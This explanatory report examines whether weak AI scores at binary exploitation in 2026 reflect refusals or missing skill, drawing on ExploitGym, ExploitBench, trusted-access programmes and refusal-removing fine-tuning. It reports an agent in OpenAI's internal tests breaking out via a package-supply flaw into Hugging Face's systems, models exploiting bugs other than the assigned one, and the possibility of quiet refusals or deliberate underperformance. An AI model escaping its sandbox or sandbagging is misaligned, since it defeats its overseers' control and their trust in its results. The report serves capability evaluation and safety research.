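# AI weakness at binary exploitation when refusals are removed: the evidence

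## What binary exploitation requires and what removing refusals removes

Binary exploitation means using a flaw in compiled software to gain unauthorised access or to run instructions of the attacker's choice on the target (code execution). Attackers do it to break in, and defenders do it to learn which bugs to fix first. In tests from the spring of 2026, most AI models did far worse at it than their general programming ability would suggest. This may be because safety training and filters make the models decline or hold back, or because the models lack the skill.

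A refused task and a failed task both score zero, but only the failure is evidence about the model's ability. If refusals explain the low scores, the model can already exploit binaries, and anyone who gets around the safeguards can use that ability. If missing skill explains them, the safeguards prevent little for now, and the main concern is whether the next model will have the skill.

Any answer also depends on the date. In May 2026, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reported that publicly released models almost never achieved code execution against V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. In September, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on the same benchmark.

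### From a flaw to code execution

Most of the bugs in these tests involve memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. A program's memory is like a long row of numbered pigeonholes. Eight of them might hold a visitor's name, one letter each, while the ninth holds the number of the instruction page that the program will turn to next. If the programmer forgot to limit the length of names, the last letter of a nine-letter name replaces that number, and the program crashes when it tries to turn to a page that does not exist.

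A crash only disrupts a program. An attacker wants to choose the address where the program continues running, and in real software, getting from a crash to that control takes a good deal of work. This work falls into five stages, which Lee and Brumley divide into 16 steps and grade automatically, without a human or AI judge.

1. Reach the flawed code. Some input makes the program run the faulty lines, and a coverage tool records that they ran.
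2. Trigger the bug. The flawed version misbehaves on an input that the repaired version handles normally. The grader runs both and compares them.
3. Build primitives. A primitive is a reusable, controlled capability built from the bug, such as reading memory at a chosen address. The grader hides a random value in memory and checks whether the model's code can fetch it. It repeats the check with the memory rearranged, so a lucky or memorised address earns nothing.
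4. Get past the mitigations, the defences that make a bug harder to exploit without fixing it. In V8 this means extending the primitives beyond the region that holds a web page's data, and the grader now puts its secret outside that region.
5. Gain code execution. The model's code has to make the target do something that no legitimate input could make it do.

The stages are less distinct in practice, because a mitigation can interfere well before the fourth. Tests also start the model at different points. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) give the model a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, and ask it to retrieve a secret that only unauthorised code execution can reach. An attempt counts as a success only if an AI judge also finds that the model used the bug it was given rather than an easier one. Lee and Brumley give the model a description of the bug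 and the patch that fixed it, but the model must work out a trigger itself. Both set known-bug tasks, in which the flaw is already public and the model must write the exploit.

Finding a bug takes different skills from exploiting it. A fuzzer, a tool that throws huge numbers of inputs at a program until something breaks, can get through the second stage without any understanding. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction, noting that a proof-of-concept input shows that a bug is real and reachable but not that an attacker could do harm with it. A model's measured performance can also differ between the two skills. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, came close to the company's strongest model at spotting vulnerabilities but trailed it considerably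 at exploiting them.

Lee and Brumley call an attack on a web application "essentially a single-step outcome" because the attacker either extracts the database or fails, without having to build primitives first. This slightly oversimplifies web attacks, which can chain several flaws together, but they do require different skills from binary exploitation. For example, a model can attack a badly written login page without knowing where anything is in memory.

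The low scores look odd when compared with ordinary programming. A programmer mostly reasons about source code, and tests and error messages show what went wrong. Wang and colleagues list what exploitation adds: the layout of memory while the program runs, the state of the processor's registers, and inputs that must satisfy several tight constraints at once. Feedback can also be poor, since a failed attempt against the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) may crash the machine and leave almost nothing to learn from. So a model that programs well could well be weak at writing exploits even without safety training. But safety training also teaches models to refuse this sort of request, so refusals could plausibly explain the low scores too.

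### The mitigations

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) gives the regions of a program's memory new starting addresses each time the program runs. An attacker may be able to overwrite a stored address and still not know which address to write. ASLR protects the program's own code only if the developers compiled it to run from any address, so ExploitGym switches the two settings together. KASLR is the same defence for the kernel, which gets a random address when the machine starts.

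A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places near a function's return address, which is where the program should continue when the function ends. Both are kept on the stack, the part of memory that also holds the running function's working data. The program checks the canary before using the return address and stops if an overlong input has changed it.

The V8 heap sandbox is designed to contain memory corruption after it happens. V8 keeps a web page's JavaScript objects in one region of memory, the heap. With the sandbox on, an object that refers to something outside that region holds the number of an entry in a separate table, where V8 looks up the real address. An attacker who corrupts the object can change the entry number but can't simply write in an address of their own, so the primitives from the third stage work only inside the region, and the attacker needs a further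 step to get out.

A hardened target is a system that runs its current production defences. ExploitBench uses hardened targets, while the main ExploitGym results come from targets with the defences switched off. A low score therefore means something different on each benchmark, even for the same model.

### What can hold a score down

Apart from missing skill, four things can lower a model's score.

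Trained refusals come from the model itself, whereas deployment filters are separate systems that block requests or outputs during use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that GPT-5.3-Codex has both: the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and added automated classifiers that monitor for suspicious activity. Filters don't necessarily reduce a model's test score to zero, because some redirect requests instead of blocking them. When the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect cyber work, they send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, so a tester who missed the switch would attribute Opus 4.8's results to Fable 5.

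Developers can also reduce the ability itself during training, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Opus 4.7, according to ITPro. A model weakened this way really does lack the skill, though because of a safety decision.

Weak elicitation means the test fails to draw out what the model can do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge several such limits in their own test. They gave each model one attempt per task, a time limit, no specialist exploitation tools, and a single set of instructions that may suit some models better than others. Lee and Brumley test for the problem directly by running the models in a plain scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and repeated attempts), then again with coaching messages during the run. For GPT-5.5 only, they also use the developer's own command-line tool. The coaching helped some models and hurt others.

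Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every bug in ExploitGym, and a model may fail some tasks because the bug is impossible to exploit. The number of tasks that at least one system has solved is therefore a better reference point for a model's score than 100%.

Researchers have three main ways of getting refusals out of the picture, and each acts on different layers.

| Method | Deployment filters | Trained refusals | Ability reduced in training | Weak elicitation |
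|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-access programme | Reduced or switched off | May remain | Remains | Remains |
| Helpful-only model | Separate; the tester has to switch them off | Absent or nearly so | Depends on when the reduction took place | Remains |
| Refusal-removing fine-tuning | Separate; the tester has to switch them off | Reduced, perhaps not to zero | Remains, unless the fine-tuning teaches the skill | Remains |

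Trusted-access programmes give vetted security professionals looser safeguards. Wang and colleagues, who used two of them, write that the programmes disable the filters but that models may still refuse because of their training. The companies describe the programmes more cautiously. In June 2026, OpenAI stated on its help page that its programme does not remove all safeguards or all refusals, and it gives the same warning about the programme's successor, Daybreak. Daybreak's effect depends on the model and the tier. OpenAI explains that approval alone changes nothing, because someone has to enable the looser setting for each request, and the switch in its coding app is off by default. A researcher with approved access could therefore run a whole test under standard safeguards by mistake.

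Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* puts exploit development in the second of its three tiers and warns that approved users may still encounter both model refusals and classifier blocks. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists ransomware development and mass data theft among the uses that an ordinary application to the programme does not unlock. "Safeguards off" therefore means that the testers disabled the deployment filters, but the model may still have been inclined to refuse.

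The boundary between the two layers has also become less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model whose trained refusals can vary by user. Astra declines a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI flags as high risk, so two testers with different accounts might be measuring slightly different behaviour.

A helpful-only model is a version that a developer has trained to follow instructions without training it to refuse. It is the cleanest of the three for telling refusal apart from inability. The best example comes from outside cybersecurity. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, the finished model refused, and the refusals alone didn't show whether it could do the job. The helpful-only version fell well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own, so the refusals were not hiding a working capability. The same comparison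 for exploit writing would be very informative, but it depends on the developer, since outsiders rarely get such models.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. GPT-5.4-Cyber, from April 2026, is the nearest commercial case of using it to remove refusals. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a variant trained to be more permissive about cyber work, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the effect as a lower refusal boundary, so some refusals remain. Further training on security work may also teach the model some security, so if the variant scores higher than the original, part of the gain could be new skill.

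### What each explanation predicts

A model's score is *a* × *p*, where *a* is the share of tasks it seriously attempts and *p* is the share of those attempts that succeed. Refusals lower *a*, and missing skill lowers *p*. For example, two hypothetical models could both score 5%, one by refusing 90% of the tasks and solving half of the rest (0.1 × 0.5), and the other by attempting every task and solving 5% of them (1 × 0.05). Removing refusals would raise the first model's score to 50% if it did as well on the tasks it used to refuse, but the second model's score would stay at 5%.

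If refusals explain the weakness, removing them should raise scores steeply, towards the level the model's general programming ability would predict. If the model lacks the skill, scores should stay low. The number of open refusals also limits how much they can explain, since a model that openly declines 40 tasks out of 1,000 can gain at most 40 successes when those refusals are removed. This limit doesn't cover quiet refusals, in which a model might work half-heartedly or declare an exploitable bug unexploitable, because a count of open refusals would miss them.

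Making the task harder while keeping access fixed can help separate refusals from a lack of skill. Switching on ASLR, for example, makes exploitation harder but barely changes how malicious a request looks, so a model held back only by refusals should score about the same with and without it. A model that lacks skill should do worse, and it should fail mostly at the technically difficult stages, after real attempts at the earlier ones. However, a model might cooperate with the early stages and refuse only when it gets close to a working exploit, and an output filter could block it at the same point. Either would look like a lack of skill on a graph of stages reached. Transcripts can help distinguish these cases because they record what the model was doing when it stopped.

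The last test is to compare different models on the same tasks, with the same time limits and access. If weak results come from a lack of skill, the ranking should broadly follow general ability. If they come from refusals, the ranking should follow how permissive each model is, and a permissive model of middling ability could beat a stronger, stricter one. In practice, access is rarely the same across companies, because their access programmes loosen different restrictions, and a newer model from the same company may differ from its predecessor in both skill and willingness.

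Successes are easier to interpret than failures. If one model writes a working exploit under the same conditions in which another fails, then at least one model could do the task within the time limit. The other model's failure could still have several causes, and a higher score from its successor doesn't show which one was responsible.

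## Exploit-writing tests run with safeguards off

ExploitGym, released in May 2026, has 898 tasks, compared with 41 in ExploitBench. Its main results come from runs with the deployment filters off. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), a group at UC Berkeley and another at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy were each planning such a test and combined their efforts when they learned of each other's plans. Security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also contributed, so the developers of six of the seven models tested had some part in it.

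### What the models had to do

Each task starts from a real flaw that the software's developers have since fixed. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in userspace programs, meaning ordinary applications and libraries that run outside the kernel, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 are in V8, and 193 are in the Linux kernel.

Where a bug comes from affects how likely it is to be exploitable. Most of the userspace bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects. Fuzzers report crashes whether or not an attacker could use them. Part of the kernel set comes from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entrants submit working exploits, so those bugs are known to be exploitable.

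The model receives the description of the bug, the input that triggers it, the program's source code and build scripts, and a compiled copy of the program. It can also connect to the target, a separate running copy that holds a freshly generated secret value called the flag. The model has two hours to retrieve the flag.

Wang and colleagues closed off the easy ways of getting the flag. They left out programs that let ordinary input run system commands, and they removed functions from V8's test shell that would have read the file directly. In the kernel tasks, the model needs administrator rights over the whole machine, because rights inside a restricted compartment aren't enough to open the file. A proxy also limited internet access to the sites needed for installing software, so models couldn't search for answers. OpenAI also limited internet access when it ran ExploitGym internally, without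 its production safeguards, in July 2026. Decipher reports that an agent in those tests exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

A captured flag counts as a success only if the model used the intended bug. Two AI judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6, check this by reading each transcript in which a model captured the flag, and people settle any disagreement. Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 58 transcripts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. The GPT-5.5 judge matched every label. The Claude judge matched 56, and in the other two it credited the model with using the intended bug when the model had used another.

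This affects the results slightly, because the Claude judge was the only one that scored Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. It misjudged two of the 28 transcripts that involved another bug, or about 7%. At that rate, Mythos Preview's total would be about five too high.

The trusted-access programmes that Wang and colleagues used cover only the GPT and Claude models. The researchers accessed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.1 through the developers' official interfaces.

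Some filtering may have remained even for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI still blocks certain requests from approved defenders, such as help with stealing credentials. OpenAI also designed a separate variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for higher-risk work, which its help page says includes exploit development. GPT-5.5 still wrote 120 working exploits under trusted access, whereas the default filters blocked every attempt when Wang and colleagues switched them back on. The models' trained refusals stayed in place throughout.

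OpenAI considers the main ExploitGym runs easier than ExploitBench because mitigations were off and the models had more information about each bug. But Lee and Brumley point out that ExploitGym scores each task as a pass or a fail. A model that builds good primitives but never gains code execution gets the same zero as one that does nothing.

### The results

| Model | Successes (of 898) | Userspace (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Kernel (of 193) | Flags captured, by any bug |
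|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 107 | 38 | 12 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 71 | 27 | 22 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 38 | 15 | 1 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 12 | 2 | 1 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (1.3%) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (0.8%) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.4%) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Wang and colleagues chose models that already scored well on coding and security benchmarks, yet the best solved almost 40 times as many tasks as the worst. Four of the seven solved fewer than 2% of the tasks, even though the filters were reportedly off, the defences were disabled and the models were given an input that triggered the vulnerability. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, did far better. So by the spring of 2026, most but not all leading models had this weakness.

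The three strongest models solved about the same share of userspace and V8 tasks, although Wang and colleagues call V8 substantially harder. Mythos Preview solved 21% of each set, GPT-5.5 solved 14% of the userspace tasks and 15% of the V8 tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 7% and 8%. The rates may be similar partly because the V8 heap sandbox was off. The counts for each domain can mislead, because the userspace set is almost three times the size of the V8 set. The models also did better on V8 bugs that people had reported than on those from fuzzers, probably because people tend to report the more serious ones.

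In one of its V8 successes, GPT-5.4, a middle-ranking model, started with an input that crashed only a debug build (a version of the program with extra internal checks) and caused a harmless error in the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying fault and got the normal version to read memory that it shouldn't. The model extended this into a way to read any memory address, and from there it reached code execution. An automated system had reported the bug in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised an exploit for it. The attack no longer worked once the researchers restored the usual defences.

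### Why the kernel separates the models

GPT-5.5 solved about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 in both userspace and V8, though Mythos Preview led in both domains. In the kernel, GPT-5.5 solved 22 tasks, Mythos Preview solved 12, and GPT-5.4 solved one. No other model solved more than one kernel task.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons why kernel exploits are hard to write, besides the poor feedback from failed attempts. Every process on the machine shares the kernel's memory, so other programs keep changing the layout that an attacker is trying to predict. Many kernel bugs are race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, and the attacker can't fully control the timing. An approach that works on one version of the kernel may also fail on another with slightly different settings.

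A model can complete some userspace tasks with standard tools and a fairly short plan, but the kernel tasks require it to keep adjusting a long plan with poor feedback. This added difficulty doesn't make the request look more malicious, so a wider gap between models on the kernel tasks would be expected if the weaker models lacked skill.

This isn't conclusive, because the researchers don't break down GPT-5.4's 36 open refusals by domain. In the worst case, all 36 could have been on kernel tasks that the model would otherwise have solved. That would be unlikely, because GPT-5.4 would then have solved only one of the 157 kernel tasks it didn't openly refuse.

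### Exploits that used a different bug

The models captured more flags than they had successes. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through a bug other than the one in the task, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them that way.

Usually the model switched to a more useful flaw close to the intended one, such as weaker input checks in neighbouring code. More rarely, it concluded that the intended bug was unexploitable and looked for a completely different way in. Some models read the source code for new flaws, and in a few cases they ran a fuzzer.

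Which number to use depends on the question. Wang and colleagues prefer successes, because a defender often wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is, and because models may remember publicly known flaws in old software. If the question is whether a model can turn memory corruption into code execution, the flag counts are informative too, since an exploit for the wrong bug also shows that ability. By flag count, the gap between the two leaders narrows to 16 tasks. The weaker models still do poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubles its total, to 36, but that is only 4% of the tasks.

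In these runs, some models concluded that the bug was unexploitable and then spent their remaining time looking for another bug. This is some evidence that they were willing to do the task, since a model avoiding it could have stopped at that conclusion.

### How much the refusals could explain

Wang and colleagues report 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1. They mention none by the other models.

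GPT-5.4 solved 54 (6.3%) of the 862 tasks that it didn't openly refuse. At the same rate, it would have solved about two of the 36 it refused (36 × 0.063 = 2.3), for a total of 56. If it had solved all 36, its total would have been 90, or 10% of the benchmark instead of 6%, which is still well short of GPT-5.5's 120.

Refusals matter even less for GLM-5.1. It refused 23 tasks and solved 4 of the other 875. At that rate, it would have solved about a tenth of a task more without the refusals. If it had solved all 23, its total would have been 27, or 3% of the benchmark.

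The accuracy of these figures depends on the count of refusals. Wang and colleagues define a refusal as a run in which the model "declines to proceed with exploit development due to safety reasons", but they don't explain how they identified such runs, and they don't report checking the count as they checked the judges.

GLM-5.1's runs lasted 118 minutes on average, out of a possible 120. If no run exceeded the limit, the 23 refused runs must have averaged roughly 40 minutes or more, since shorter ones would have pulled the overall average below 118. GLM-5.1 therefore seems to have either worked on at least some of these tasks for a while before refusing or continued after refusing.

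Late refusals are a reason to take the higher estimates seriously. A model might refuse just as its exploit starts to work, in which case the refused tasks would be the most promising ones. The ceiling of 27, which allows for this, is half of GPT-5.4's score.

Quiet refusals are harder to rule out, but they would have to be common to explain GPT-5.4's lower score. If GPT-5.4 were as good as GPT-5.5 and solved 13.4% of the tasks it seriously attempted, its 54 successes would correspond to about 400 serious attempts. It would then have held back on the other 500 or so tasks and refused openly in only 36 of them.

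GPT-5.4's activity doesn't fit this explanation well. On an average task, it spent 103 minutes and its scaffold called it 444 times, compared with 375 for GPT-5.5. If it had abandoned hundreds of tasks at the start, its average time would have been much lower. The averages can't rule out that it filled the time with half-hearted work, but when Wang and colleagues read the transcripts, they singled out Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for giving up early.

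Open refusals therefore explain very little of the weakness in GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1. No refusals were reported for Opus 4.6, and what it did with extra time is better evidence.

### What happened with six hours instead of two

GPT-5.5 hit the two-hour limit on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. To see whether more time would help, the researchers raised the limit to six hours for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. They left out the other models because of the cost.

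Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first 30 minutes and then almost stopped gaining. Mythos Preview was still gaining at the end of the six hours. It had 127 successes at two hours and 204 at six, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the research centre that led the work.

Opus 4.6 seems to have kept working through the plateau, though it hardly ever produced another exploit after the first half-hour. In its ordinary two-hour runs, it spent 67 minutes on an average task, and its scaffold called it 286 times, compared with 289 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview, which comes from the same company and used the same scaffold, solved ten times as many tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.6 could solve a narrow set of straightforward tasks but lacked the sustained reasoning that harder ones need.

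That is the most natural reading, though the comparison is imperfect because training may have made the two models differ in how often they refuse as well as in skill. Still, a model that was deliberately underperforming would be unlikely to make hundreds of calls on a task first.

Mythos Preview has 157 successes at two hours in the main results, but the newsletter reports 127 at the same limit in the extended runs, and the difference is unexplained. If the same setup can produce totals 30 apart, a single run is an imprecise measure, and the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 (157 to 120 in the main results) may be mostly noise. If the setup changed, the two totals aren't comparable. Neither possibility comes close to accounting for the gap with Opus 4.6.

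### Other explanations for the low scores

Some of the bugs may be unexploitable, so it helps to count only the 239 tasks on which at least one model succeeded in any run, including the six-hour runs. Of these, Mythos Preview solved 66% in its main run, GPT-5.5 solved 50%, GPT-5.4 solved 23% and Opus 4.6 solved 6%. Every model's success rate is higher on this count, but the ratios between them stay the same. Unexploitable bugs can't explain why one model fails where another succeeds, but they do affect whether the best models were weak in absolute terms. At least 239 of the bugs are exploitable and the true number could be a good deal higher, so Mythos Preview's 17.5% might represent a fairly high share of what was possible or only a modest one.

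The overlap between the two leaders suggests that having only one attempt per task lowered their scores by a fair amount. Both solved the same 91 tasks, but GPT-5.5 also solved 29 that Mythos Preview missed, and Mythos Preview solved 66 that GPT-5.5 missed. Some of those misses probably reflect different strengths, while others may be bad luck that a second attempt would have fixed. The five weaker models together solved 61 different tasks, and at least one of the leaders also solved 57 of those, leaving only four that both leaders missed.

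The time limit also affected some models more than others because they worked at different speeds. GPT-5.5 took about five steps a minute, Mythos Preview about three and GLM-5.1 about two. GLM-5.1 used nearly all of its two hours on most tasks, so it may have been partway through some exploits when time ran out. GLM-5.1 had four successes and Opus 4.6 had fifteen, but GLM-5.1's failures are weaker evidence of missing skill because Opus 4.6 failed with plenty of time available.

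OpenAI had to adjust for response speed in later tests. According to a footnote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI ran ExploitGym on an early version of its API that responds faster than the public one, then rescaled the recorded times to match public speeds. Some of the resulting estimates exceed the two-hour and six-hour limits.

The models did not all have quite the same instructions. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that all the models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues give a more specific account, stating that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. The file may have helped Mythos Preview stay ahead of GPT-5.5, but it can't be necessary for a high score, because GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks without it.

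The lack of specialist exploitation tools could well have hidden some ability too, and a later result for GPT-5.5 suggests that test conditions make a large difference. The Decoder reported figures from OpenAI in which GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% on ExploitGym, almost double the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues measured. Lack of skill alone cannot explain the lower score. The May scores are better read as what each model managed in one two-hour attempt with general-purpose tools than as the limit of its ability.

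In the same set of figures, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%. OpenAI describes the updated Cyber variant as both more permissive and more capable, so an unknown part of its gain over the other model comes from added skill rather than fewer refusals.

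## Comparisons that change only the safeguards or only the defences

A single score reflects everything that can hold a model back. If researchers run the same model twice on the same tasks and change only one thing, most of those causes can't explain a difference between the two scores. Unexploitable bugs and poor instructions, for example, are the same in both runs.

Filters mainly affect *a*, the share of tasks that the model seriously attempts, whereas defences such as ASLR mainly affect *p*, the share of attempts that succeed. Changing only the filters shows how many successes they prevented, while changing only the defences shows how much the score depends on the technical difficulty of the task. In both cases, some of the difference may be due to chance, because a model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed.

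### GPT-5.5 with its filters on and off

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's default filters switched back on. The filters stopped the model before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, an average of 4.4 requests to the model got through, compared with 375 calls per task in the main run. The model was still examining the target when the filters stopped it and had made no progress towards an exploit.

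With the filters off, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks. A member of the public using the model with the filters on would have got no solutions. The filters were the only reason for failure on those 120 tasks, but the model failed the other 778 even without them.

The filtered result does not measure skill. A tester with only public access would have seen GPT-5.5 solve no tasks and ranked it below GLM-5.1, which solved four. Later filters are likely to distort scores even more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model from July 2026, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

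The split between 120 and 778 depends on how the test counts successes and how well it elicits the model's ability. GPT-5.5 captured the flag on another 90 tasks using a different bug, so counting those, the filters hid 210 working exploits. In OpenAI's later test, GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, which would be about 233 of the 898 tasks. The model could therefore have solved some of the 778 failed tasks under better conditions, but about three-quarters of the benchmark remained unsolved.

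The comparison is only fair if both runs used the same tasks and prompts. Wang and colleagues do not state how many tasks the filtered run covered, but the reported block rate of 88.2% is consistent with blocking 792 of the full benchmark's 898 tasks. It doesn't fit a re-run of only the 120 solved tasks, because blocking 105 would give 87.5% and blocking 106 would give 88.3%. Some other subset is still possible. The prompts were probably the same, since the researchers describe the filtered run as using "default prompting" and GPT-5.5 had no special instructions in the main run.

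Trusted access may also have changed slightly more than the filters. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes sample responses to a request for a demonstration exploit against a known flaw in web software. Under default access, either a filter flags the chat or the model declines. Under trusted access, the model writes the demonstration and tests it. If the programme also makes the model more willing, then trained refusals, rather than filters, hid some of the 120 successes. Those successes would still count as evidence of the effect of refusals.

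### Removing trained refusals from gpt-oss

Removing trained refusals usually means retraining the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Attackers could do the same, so OpenAI wanted to know before release how dangerous the retrained model might be.

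The researchers made one version of the model that almost never refused unsafe requests and another that also had extra training on security tasks. They tested the original and retrained models on puzzles from professional hacking competitions and on five simulated networks, and compared them with o3, an OpenAI model from earlier that year.

Retraining gpt-oss barely helped. The version with security training did slightly better on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. No version beat o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

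The original gpt-oss never refused any of the security tests, so removing refusals could not recover any lost performance. o3 also rarely refused, doing so 0.7% of the time. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to a general weakness at long tasks rather than a lack of security knowledge. The model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools, made too little use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

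The model still gave up early after the researchers had trained it to comply and then rewarded it for solving security puzzles, so giving up was unlikely to be an unstated refusal.

In the biology half of the same study, the original model scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline. The retraining could therefore uncover an ability that refusals had hidden, which makes the flat security results more convincing.

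The researchers also tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, including letting it choose the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They extrapolated from their existing scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

This study is only indirect evidence about binary exploitation. Its 264 training puzzles included some binary exploitation, but also cryptography, forensics and web attacks, and the main results don't separate them. Competition puzzles are also much smaller than V8 or the Linux kernel. gpt-oss was well behind the models of spring 2026, so its failures are weak evidence of why those models failed. Still, in at least one case, researchers removed a model's refusals, trained it further and found no hidden skill in attacking computers.

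### Models sold as more permissive

OpenAI has since released three cyber-permissive models, each a retrained version of a standard one. In most cases OpenAI also changed the model's abilities, which makes it hard to tell how much the trained refusals matter.

OpenAI did so with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), the retrained model can also reverse-engineer binaries, which means analysing compiled software for weaknesses. 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI describing the model as "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities". OpenAI does not appear to have published test scores comparing it with GPT-5.4.

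The May 2026 preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber is a cleaner case. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant increase in ability. In June, it replaced the preview with the more capable full version. The published scores are:

| Version of GPT-5.5-Cyber | Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| May preview | CyberGym | 81.8% | 81.9% |
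| June full version | CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| June full version | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| June full version | ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% |

On CyberGym, where models reproduce known vulnerabilities, making GPT-5.5 more permissive barely changed its score. This was expected, because GPT-5.5 already solves 82% of the tasks and so can't be refusing many of them. The score for the more permissive preview comes from SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*, and the others come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Reproducing a vulnerability only requires triggering the bug, not writing an exploit. There seems to be no published exploit-writing score for the preview, so the comparison that would best isolate the effect of trained refusals on exploit writing is missing.

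The full version gained the most on ExploitGym, 13.55 percentage points. Fewer refusals could explain some of this gain, since models are more likely to refuse to write exploits than to reproduce bugs. But even if fewer refusals explain all of it, GPT-5.5-Cyber still failed about 60% of the tasks.

It may also have refused some of those. In August 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal test of how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing a login. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of them, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

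In the same test, removing the filters made little difference because almost all the refusals came from the model's training. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, the access tier that removes them. A tester who saw a low score on requests like these with the filters off would be wrong to attribute it to a lack of skill.

The ExploitGym results also came from models with their trained refusals in place, but GPT-5.5 can't have refused 98% of those tasks. It had 120 successes, and a 98% refusal rate would have allowed at most 18. A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the request. One of OpenAI's examples asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts browser cookies, which looks a lot like theft, while tasks in an exploit-writing benchmark run on an isolated machine with a dummy secret.

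Results on ExploitBench indicate that trained refusals were not the main thing holding back the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that benchmark either. Under the standard limit of 300 turns (rounds in which the model acts and sees the result), GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters off did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though GPT-5.6 Sol declined almost every request in OpenAI's refusal test and GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted almost all of them.

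GPT-5.6-Cyber was ahead on ExploitGym, and its deficit on ExploitBench shrank when OpenAI doubled the limit to 600 turns. The Cyber model tends to reason at greater length, so the standard limit may have prevented some successes. OpenAI also trained it specifically in exploit development, which may explain its lead on ExploitGym. However, the retraining made the model worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports. The difference between a Cyber model and its standard version is therefore a poor measure of the effect of refusals alone.

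### The same tasks with the defences on

The other kind of comparison keeps the safeguards the same and makes the target harder to attack. Wang and colleagues had each model retry every task it had solved in the main run, this time with the standard mitigations on. These are ASLR and stack canaries for userspace programs, and ASLR and the heap sandbox for V8. For the kernel, they are KASLR and limits on user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives ordinary programs access to more of the kernel's code.

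| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | Total | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
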